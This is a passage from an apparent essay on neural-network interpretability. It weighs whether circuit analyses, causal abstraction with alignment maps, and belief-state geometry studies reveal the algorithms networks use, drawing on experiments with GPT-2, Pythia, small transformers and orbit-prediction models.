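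*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two of these difficulties. Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. The claim "GPT-2 computes indirect object identification" has both problems. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that these 26 heads reproduce most of GPT-2's preference for one name over the other on these templates when everything else is replaced with its average activity.

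### Explaining the mistakes

The hardest test of a circuit's faithfulness is whether it reproduces the model's mistakes. In 100,000 sentences of the original kind, Zhang and colleagues found 884 in which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name. The published circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the correct name, so it doesn't explain why the model failed.

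Circuits found by automated methods did little better, reproducing between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though researchers had selected them by KL divergence without reference to correct answers. This is partly because errors are rare in this task, and partly because the wrong answer tends to win by a small margin, so any small disturbance can change the result. Comparing errors with equally close correct answers considerably narrowed the gap in reproduction rates on some other tasks, but on the name task a gap remained for every circuit.

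Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the published circuit was missing. They added 63 combinations of a head and a sentence position to it and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, on which GPT-2 made 225 errors. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. When they instead biased the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

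The additions brought in information about the object John was giving away. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing that information with what the heads would have supplied for "snack" restored the right name. Whether John gives away a bone or a snack doesn't affect which of the two people receives it, so this partly explains why GPT-2 goes wrong.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers report agreement on the model's successes and errors separately, as a necessary but not sufficient test. They needed a rule for the right answer to sort the sentences into those two groups, even though they judged the circuit only by its agreement with the model. So the practitioners' own standard, agreement with the model, works best with a task specification, but it doesn't require an argument for why the recipient's name is the right prediction.

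## The same-or-different task: what causal abstraction can and cannot establish

A network's right answers don't show which procedure it uses, as the dispute over the modular-addition networks made clear. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. Researchers change an intermediate result in both a simple algorithm and the network, and check whether the outputs change in the same way. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a system, whether a brain or an artificial network, carries out an algorithm only if the two match in this way.

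The main example is a puzzle from psychology called hierarchical equality. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a diamond and a circle shown with a smiling and a frowning face, because both pairs differ. It is no for two diamonds shown with a smiling and a frowning face. People and chimpanzees succeed at this task, but pigeons have not. Trained neural networks have generalised correctly on such tasks, though some researchers had argued that they could not, and this raises the question of what procedure the networks use.

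### Two circuits with the same answers

Suppose the objects are coded as 0 or 1, so that the puzzle has four inputs, A₁ to A₄. The task specification is a table of 16 rows. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that satisfy it. The two-step circuit checks each pair and then compares the results:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- The output is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

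In the one-step circuit, a variable D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Another variable, D₁, records whether A₁ = A₂, but nothing in the circuit uses D₁.

Both circuits are causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule, most simply with a constant. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the value the variable would have had on a different input. Activation patching does the same to parts of a network.

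Take the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is 0. Now replace the first comparison with its value on an input whose first pair differs:

| Circuit | First comparison (B₁ or D₁) | Other variable (B₂ or D₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, left alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-step, B₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-step, left alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step, D₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

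The intervention changes the answer of the two-step circuit and has no effect on the one-step circuit. A task specification can't distinguish the circuits, because they agree on all 16 inputs. A normative account can't either, because any argument for why a system should compute this function applies equally to both. In Marr's terms, they differ only at the algorithmic level, and one has to intervene to tell them apart.

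Recording the circuits' activity alone could also mislead a researcher, because D₁ tracks the first comparison perfectly. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. D₁ fails the second condition because the system doesn't use the information it carries for the task.

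### When an algorithm matches a network

A network has far more variables than the two-step circuit, so a comparison between them needs a translation. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and *i* an intervention on the network. Run(L_i) gives the values of all the network's variables after that intervention. The map τ translates those values into values of the algorithm's variables, and the map ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. The two match exactly if, for every intervention allowed,

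τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose parameters they chose by hand. One neuron computes A₁ − A₂ and another computes A₂ − A₁, with negative results replaced by zero. If the inputs are equal, both neurons are at zero; otherwise, one of them is active. B₁ therefore corresponds to the two neurons having equal activity.

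Trained networks are seldom this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues could not find the two-step algorithm in a network trained on this puzzle by assigning groups of neurons to variables. They found it only after rotating the space of neural activity. To see why a rotation could help, suppose that the sum of two neurons' activities encodes the first comparison and their difference encodes the second. In one run, the activities are 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. In a second run, on a different input, they are 2 and −2, so the sum is 0 and the difference is 4. To copy only the first comparison from the second run into the first run, the researcher combines the new sum, 0, with the old difference, 2, which gives activities of 1 and −1. Neither neuron had its new value in either run, so patching them one at a time could not have produced this state.

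The translation from network activity to the algorithm's variables is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search finds one by training a rotation to make the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the two outputs agree.

### A translation that does the work itself

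Even the one-step circuit passes the test if the map is flexible enough. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, which correctly gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ at 0 requires D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The output becomes 1, as in the two-step circuit, and the two circuits also match for every other input and intervention.

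This seems like cheating because the output reads only D₂, and the intervention meant to change the first comparison overwrites D₂ with the answer the two-step circuit would give. The second comparison does not exist in the one-step circuit until the map constructs it.

A rule that allows only rotations would block this particular trick. With a rotation, the effect of an interchange depends only on the difference between the two runs. When D₁ is 1 in the original run and 0 in the other, matching the two-step circuit requires D₂ to rise to 1 if it is 0 in both runs, and to fall to 0 if it is 1 in both runs. The difference between the runs is the same in both cases, so a rotation would push D₂ in the same direction each time and get at least one case wrong.

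Geiger and colleagues admit that one might feel strongly that the one-step circuit does not really implement the two-step algorithm. But if the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept any map that satisfies the matching condition, because researchers can use it to control the system in terms they understand. That control is real, but in the example it depends on the researcher's map carrying out half of the algorithm, so it is a poor basis for saying that the circuit was carrying out the algorithm before anyone intervened.

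### Any algorithm that gives the right answers

This is an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if the mapping between physical and computational states is loose enough, claims about which computation a system performs become trivial. Many philosophers assumed that stricter requirements about causes and counterfactuals would prevent this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that these requirements are not enough for neural networks.

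The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm, and it must solve the task. If these assumptions hold, some alignment map makes the algorithm match the network perfectly under interchange interventions.

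The proof constructs a map that acts like a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct state in every layer, so the map can recover the input from that state, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. An interchange intervention combines variable values from different inputs, usually in a way that no ordinary run does. The map can assign such a combination to any unused network state, so it can be built to use one from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The second and third assumptions ensure that the information and the required states exist. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting.

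They summarise the theorem as showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, but the last assumption requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a network trained on addition is really sorting lists. But with unrestricted maps, a large enough network trained on addition would match every possible procedure for adding. In terms of Marr's levels, the function the network computes is as easy to check as before, but causal abstraction alone gives no information about the algorithm, which is what researchers hoped to learn from it.

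### What happens when researchers train the maps

A map that exists in theory may still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps by training them. They began with small networks that were over 99% accurate on the same-or-different task. With rotations, the score for the two-step algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that this layer no longer holds the comparisons in a usable form. With neural networks as non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer.

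They also tried an algorithm that keeps a copy of the first object and works out everything else in the final step. All three kinds of map, including one limited to individual neurons, scored about 50% on it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a perfect map exists, and the team found no sign that different inputs produced identical activity. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, the non-linear map scored over 99% on them, so it had probably been too small to learn the whole table. In practice, a low score doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent, and some false explanations may fail only because the map is too weak.

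In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use a known algorithm. The task involved three pairs, and the right answer was yes if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match, checks whether the last two both match, and answers yes if either is true. A second algorithm checks the middle pair separately from the other two. In a network trained to use the first algorithm, rotations gave that algorithm a perfect score from the second layer onwards, while the second scored about 0.75. In a network trained to use the second algorithm, the first scored about 0.65. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms almost perfect scores in both networks, so the scores could no longer be used to tell which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

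On the same-or-different task, the most flexible maps scored over 80% even on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The team then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on naming the person who receives something. Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned this task, but non-linear maps scored 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

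The theorem requires the network to solve the task. A random network doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply and, strictly speaking, the algorithm is not an abstraction of that network. The random network probably still scores high because interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with an intervention. Every scored run in the same-or-different experiments had one, and each time the map could write a state into the network that led to the desired output. Wrong answers that the network gives without an intervention don't lower the score.

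A simple safeguard is to report the network's ordinary accuracy next to the score, as Sutter and colleagues do. This requires knowing the right answers. It identifies the random networks, but it wouldn't have helped with the network trained on three pairs, which was over 99.9% accurate and matched both algorithms.

### Is it enough to allow only rotations?

Rotations did much better in these experiments. In the largest Pythia model, their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training and was close to perfect only at the end. Researchers who allow only rotations rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information along directions in activation space. Geiger and colleagues list many studies that found variables this way in tasks from arithmetic to sentiment analysis. They add that as of 2025 nobody had found a causal variable with a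 non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have nonlinear representations, and methods that only look for linear ones would have trouble finding them in a large model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but say they can't justify this formally. They also found that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. They advise deciding case by case, and weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity when there is no good reason to expect linear representations.

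None of these reasons for restricting the map concerns what the task requires. The linear hypothesis is about how networks store information, so if true, it would justify the restriction just as well for a network that gets everything wrong. We still need a theory of the mechanism here, and Marr's computational level doesn't supply one.

### Counting the explanations that pass

The trouble also arises without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. This is the opposite of one comparison in the same-or-different task.

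They first searched this network for circuits and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for consistent ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where interventions matched them. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

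Larger networks had more competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but adding more than about four functions didn't reduce them further.

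These totals need some caution because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm but place it in different parts of the network. Many of the 45,543 may therefore disagree much less than they appear to. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an interpretation has few chances to fail. The researchers did find the same kind of problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But nobody has done such a count for a language model, and it may be impossible.

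A more precise specification would not reduce the numbers. The specification of XOR is already complete, and every one of the circuits satisfies it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that there is a single ideal explanation of how a network produces its outputs, which consists of the network's own internal computations. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer, which is more demanding than reproducing the outputs. Méloux's counts don't refute the claim that there is one true explanation, since it could exist even if the usual tests don't single it out. But whether an intermediate step matches depends on which translations one allows, which is the difficulty that Sutter's theorem exposed.

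Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters if a network has many explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and make the same predictions, and they don't consider this a problem. Several explanations may serve equally well if researchers only want to predict or control a network, but to learn which algorithm it uses, they need some further way to choose among them.

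### Virtues of an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, proposes criteria for such choices. It calls them explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The three that matter most for choosing between rivals are simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness.

Simplicity has several measures, including the number of entities an explanation mentions and the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

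log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data already observed. Fruitfulness is the probability that E gives to data that were not available when someone proposed it. It resembles a model's performance on a test set, as opposed to the data it was trained on.

An unrestricted alignment map does badly on these criteria if the map counts as part of the explanation. "The network compares each pair and then compares the results" is short, but a table that assigns a network state to every mixture of inputs is enormous. The combination is also easy to vary, because anyone who prefers another algorithm can train a new map for the same network. The criteria are less helpful with Méloux's small circuits, many of which are almost equally simple. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

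The virtues that *Evaluating Explanations* describes as normative are norms for deciding which explanation to believe. They do not specify what the system ought to compute, so calling them normative does not support Marr. An explanation could be simple and fruitful even if the network's behaviour were useful to no one.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Fruitfulness separates some cases that interchange intervention accuracy could not. In their main experiment with Pythia, Sutter and colleagues tested the map on new sentences, but the names in them could have appeared in the map's training data. When they tested it on entirely new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with a randomly initialised model. With the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation reasonably well. The map for the random network had apparently memorised facts about particular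 names, while the trained model contained something more general that the map could use.

Geiger and colleagues make prediction central to their account. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, and they usually want to know what it will do next. If we think a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces is using the two-step algorithm, we should expect her to solve it with shapes and arrows too, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A far-fetched translation would probably not support such predictions, because it has little to do with how the system handles new objects. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* likewise classifies explanations along four axes, one of which is scope of generalization.

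Prediction alone doesn't rule out the one-step circuit, though. If the child's visual system codes the arrows as 0 and 1, both circuits give the right answer for every combination of inputs. The difference would matter only if she had to learn something new, such as how to tell whether two unfamiliar objects match. She could learn that one comparison and reuse the rest of the two-step algorithm, but with the one-step circuit she might have to learn the whole combination again. This may be why Geiger and colleagues say that explaining behaviour in new settings also requires considering how the system learns.

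Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal findings help with prediction in practice. They tried to predict whether Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct would answer new questions correctly. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price *q* lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, so the right answer is yes exactly when *l* < *q* < *u*. The model was right 96% of the time on ordinary questions in dollars, but 91% of the time when they changed the currency format.

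Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses an algorithm and a rotation that researchers have already found for the task. Given a new question, it takes the activity that encodes the algorithm's key variable and copies it into the model's runs on several old questions that the model answered correctly. It then checks whether the model's outputs match what the algorithm would give with that value of the variable. If they do, the model is probably handling the new question the same way it handled the old ones, so the method predicts a correct answer.

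Huang and colleagues measured success by the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the price questions with a changed currency, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, while the model's own confidence in its answer scored at most 0.631. Across five tasks, each changed in two ways, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. It improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, including ones that train a classifier on internal activity without testing whether the model uses that activity.

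On questions like those used to develop the methods, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. For the name task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 and confidence 0.935. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, confidence was slightly better, at 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about law and algebra share little besides their format, so the known algorithm covers only a small part of what the model does.

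Huang and colleagues also compared places in the network that might hold the key variable. Places with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally better predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but this relationship disappeared once that accuracy approached 1. Some early layers had strong causal effects but predicted little, probably because the model computes the variable there whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between representations that do equally well under intervention by how well they predict correctness. That would be a practical way to reduce the number of explanations that pass Méloux's tests.

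These results partly support the title of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Features that the model used were more reliable on changed questions than features that only correlated with right answers. But causal tests are not sufficient, since the map for the random Pythia model passed one and then failed on new names.

### Does "the same task" bring back a standard of correctness?

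The prediction test in Huang's study needs a task specification at almost every stage, so it wouldn't satisfy a critic of Marr who wants a standard that refers only to what the network does. The old questions have to be ones the model answered correctly, and the goal is to predict whether a new answer is right. The specification also determines which new questions count as the same task. Changing every dollar sign to a lira sign doesn't affect which of three numbers is largest, but changing only the sign on the item's price could reverse the right answer.

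One could remove some of this by testing whether an explanation predicts the model's actual output, right or wrong. Hanna's account of GPT-2 would pass such a test if it correctly predicted that the model would date a war's start after its end, and no one would have to call that answer a mistake. But the researcher still has to decide which new inputs the explanation should cover. Without some limit, an explanation of how GPT-2 completes dates would fail because it doesn't predict how the model responds to a request for a recipe. It would be enough to state the domain and what the model does within it, which is the more modest version of the weak claim.

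This does very little to support the middle claim. Huang and colleagues define the correct answers to factual questions with a lookup table and give no argument for why a model should produce them. As with the name task, an account of the purpose could help researchers choose which features to vary, but the method works just as well whatever their reason for choosing them.

Geiger and colleagues' third condition for representation is that a state must be capable of being wrong. Suppose B₂ represents whether two faces have the same expression. If both are smiling and an intervention sets B₂ to 0, then B₂ is wrong. As with Olah's detectors, calling this an error requires a rule for the part, which the rule for the whole task doesn't provide. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the two comparisons should be 1 and 0. If both are wrong, they are 0 and 1, which still differ, so the output is still 0, which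 is correct. Anyone who says that a part of a network represents something therefore needs a specification for that part, even when every answer the network gives is right.

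## Prediction and arithmetic: whether the correct solution reveals the mechanism

Marr would have derived the specification for part of a network from the problem, by working out how an ideal system would solve the task and then looking for that system's intermediate results in the network. Researchers have tried this with networks that predict sequences, estimate hidden quantities, track the motion of planets and add numbers. In some cases they could predict from the ideal solution what they would find, but in others it led them to look for something the network didn't contain.

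### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

Suppose a machine prints one letter at a time and has two hidden states. In state 1 it prints A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and in state 2 it does the reverse. After each letter it stays in its current state with 90% probability and otherwise switches. This machine is a hidden Markov model. Someone who sees only the letters can't be sure which state the machine is in, but can update a probability for each state after every letter. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state.

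At the start, the two states are equally likely. If the first letter is A, Bayes's rule raises the probability of state 1 to 0.8, and the chance of a switch then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Further letters change it in the same way:

| Letters so far | Probability of state 1 | Probability that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| A, A | 0.84 | 0.70 |
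| A, B | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| B, A | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two rows contain the same letters but lead to different predictions, so counting letters isn't enough. For any hidden Markov model, the update after seeing a letter *x* is

η′ = η*T*ₓ / (sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ)

where η is the list of current probabilities and *T*ₓ is a table giving, for each pair of states, the probability of printing *x* while moving from the first to the second. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

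### A fractal derived from the task

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line, and with three it is a point in a triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. The beliefs that an ideal predictor of Mess3 can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the letters without telling it about the hidden states. They then used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional activity, and found a plane in which the activity formed nearly the same fractal.

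Regression can find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several controls. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle. The fractal still appeared for inputs they had left out of the regression, and it emerged gradually during training.

In Mess3, the next-letter probabilities determine the belief, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. To distinguish the belief from the probabilities, Shai and colleagues used a second process, which repeatedly prints two random bits and then their XOR. An observer who knows that a new triple is about to start gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and so does an observer who has just seen the first bit of a triple. After one more bit, only the second observer can predict the next bit with certainty. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two situations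 even while they give the same next-bit probabilities.

The trained network did keep them apart. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). For distances between next-bit probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. No single layer contained the whole geometry, so the team had to combine the activity of all the layers to recover it.

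This is better evidence for the middle claim than anything from modular addition or GPT-2's circuits. Someone who found the fractal without the theory could describe its shape, but could not say what a point in it represents or why a network trained only to predict the next token distinguishes histories that lead to the same next-token prediction. The argument about ideal prediction explains both. It uses the training objective as the standard for judging the network, and it led to a finding few people would have reached by cataloguing neurons.

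However, the argument shows only what information a good predictor needs, not how the network stores it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that solves the XOR process perfectly but whose activity does not represent the beliefs linearly. They also note that they found the beliefs but did not test whether the network has a circuit for updating them.

### What attention does to Bayes's rule

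Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for that circuit. Bayes's rule goes through the letters in order, using each belief to calculate the next. Attention gathers information from all earlier positions at once, so a single attention layer can't follow the rule directly. They proposed that it instead starts from the long-run average belief π and adds a separate correction for each earlier letter, as if that letter were the only evidence:

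approximate belief = π + Σ (belief given only that letter − π)

In the two-state machine, the approximation starts from 0.5, the long-run probability of state 1. An A that has just appeared adds 0.24, and this correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 for each step back in time. After two As, the approximation gives 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.93, but the exact answer is 0.84. After three, it gives 1.09, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

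In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the activity just after the attention step formed a fractal quite different from the ideal one. This fractal closely matched the approximation for a middle range of the process's settings and deviated increasingly outside that range. The MLP then warped it into the ideal beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention step from their equations but did not fully explain the MLP's part.

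They also correctly predicted when a network would need a second attention head. For some settings of Mess3, the corrections should alternate between positive and negative with distance. A head's attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce that pattern. Networks with one head predicted less well on these settings. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones, as predicted.

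A researcher who searched only for ideal beliefs would not have understood the middle of this network. The successful prediction combined the ideal solution with a fact about attention, so it was a prediction about the best solution available to this kind of network.

### Stranger processes and larger models

Some sequences have no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the theory to two of them. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate the first. No finite quantum system can generate the second, but it still has a compact three-dimensional mathematical description. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on these sequences represented the beliefs defined by the compact descriptions. Across these processes and Mess3, the angles between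 the networks' representations matched the theory with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.36 to 0.88 for approximations that remember only the last three tokens.

The networks ran on ordinary computers, but they can store the coordinates of a quantum state as ordinary numbers because their activity varies continuously. The result also shows that "the ideal solution" depends on a choice. Infinitely many machines with hidden states can generate the same sequences, so a researcher has to decide which machine's states the beliefs are about. Riechers and colleagues chose the smallest description, which was a good guess. Someone who had considered only classical machines would have found a poor match and might have concluded that the network had no such beliefs.

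Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each one prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers had designed 30 of these, so the language models were unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. Linear regression recovered the beliefs from the language models' activity, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the activity for one belief with that for another, the language models' predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

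The models' actual predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that activity in earlier layers usually contained enough information for better predictions than the model gave. They also selected processes that the models could predict well, and acknowledge that the interventions may have worked by changing the part of the belief that concerns only the next letter.

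*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test than one using strings of random letters. A language model writes ordinary text while the researchers nudge its internal activity according to a hidden Markov chain. Transformers trained on this text also developed the predicted belief geometry. The chain influenced their representation of the hidden variable itself, which formed a ring, although the ring was not the dominant pattern in their activity.

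### Two algorithms for the same ideal predictions

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) compares transformers with belief propagation, an exact method for predicting sequences that have a hidden tree structure. In a simple grammar, for example, a sentence consists of phrases, which consist of words. Belief propagation first works upwards from the words seen so far to beliefs about the phrases and then about larger units. It then works downwards to predict the next word. In the paper's artificial languages, which have four levels, this takes seven steps.

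If every sentence has a tree of the same shape, a shortcut can keep the upward pass and replace the whole downward pass with a single final step, for a total of five steps. Both methods give the same ideal predictions. To tell them apart, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers on two languages that shared their higher levels but had different words. The full method should make a network's representations of a sentence and its translation most similar in the middle layers, while the shortcut should make them most similar just before the output.

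The researchers found networks of both kinds. The kind depended on the amount of training data and on how often sentences mixed the two languages. When they replaced 10% of the phrases with their translations, the networks consistently resembled the full method, but without mixing, the shortcut fitted better. The researchers therefore got two precise candidates from the ideal solution, but had to examine the networks' activity to choose between them.

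The theory also led to a new prediction about ordinary language models. If early layers add more abstract information while keeping the earlier information, then subtracting what the previous layer predicts should make translations look more alike. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this across most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences with their Polish and Romanian translations.

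### Good estimates without ideal beliefs

Máté Lengyel, who had defended Marr's three levels against Pillow's criticism, is also an author of a study in which the ideal solution was a poor guide to the network. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained small networks on three tasks with known Bayesian solutions:

- In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond noisily to the same stimulus, and the network has to estimate the stimulus.
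- In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different stimulus, and the network has to estimate the sum of the two.
- In Kalman filtering, a recurrent network has to follow a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements.

An ideal system gives more weight to more reliable evidence. Suppose two instruments read 10 and 14, and their errors have variances of 1 and 3. The best estimate is (10/1 + 14/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 11, with a variance of 0.75. Readings of 9 and 17 from the same instruments give the same estimate and variance. A system that stored only the estimate and its variance could not tell these two pairs of readings apart.

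Kalburge and Lengyel based their test on this loss of information. Earlier researchers had recovered the ideal belief from similar networks and took this as evidence that the networks represented probabilities. But a decoder can also calculate the belief from the raw readings, so a "copycat" network that only passes its inputs along would give the same result. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also required that the inputs be hard to reconstruct from the network's activity. They call the combined test the functional information bottleneck. For each network, they trained one decoder to recover the belief and another to recover the inputs, and compared the results with those for a copycat and for a network built to store probabilities.

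In the first two tasks, the trained networks gave good estimates, and the decoder could recover the belief quite well. But the inputs were as easy to recover from these networks as from the copycat. The recurrent networks for Kalman filtering also estimated accurately. They discarded some of the earlier measurements, though less than an ideal filter would, and the belief was harder to recover from their activity than from that of either comparison network. Both measures got worse during training. Shrinking the recurrent network from 13 units to 5 made no difference, even though this left very little room to store old measurements.

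The requirement to discard the inputs is strict, since a network might store an ideal belief alongside other information that could be useful later. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also applied a weaker test, checking whether a linear decoder can read the belief from the activity about as well as a more powerful decoder can. Both the networks and the copycat passed for cue combination. For coordinate transformation, the trained networks did better than the copycat but no better than they had before training. For Kalman filtering, there was little sign that the networks encoded the belief in this linearly readable way.

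The training objective may explain part of the contrast with Shai's results. Kalburge and Lengyel trained their networks to minimise the squared error of a single output number. In the first two tasks, a network can do this by finding the centre of the ideal belief, without representing how uncertain that belief is. Next-token prediction instead penalises every badly chosen probability. This explanation works less well for Kalman filtering, because a good filter has to weigh each measurement against the reliability of its current estimate. None of these studies applied the bottleneck test to transformers that predict tokens, so the two sets of findings don't directly contradict each other.

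### Orbits with and without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

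They trained the model further to predict the size of the force, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

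This test measures how the model behaves when it learns a new task, but doesn't reveal what the model computed when it predicted orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside Vafa's model and found one likely cause of the failure. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. It had learned only a rough map of space (R² of about 0.86), and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate the force.

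Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make the predictions more stable. They varied how many earlier positions the network could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, because the second difference that Marr and Hildreth used to find edges gives the acceleration when one applies it to positions:

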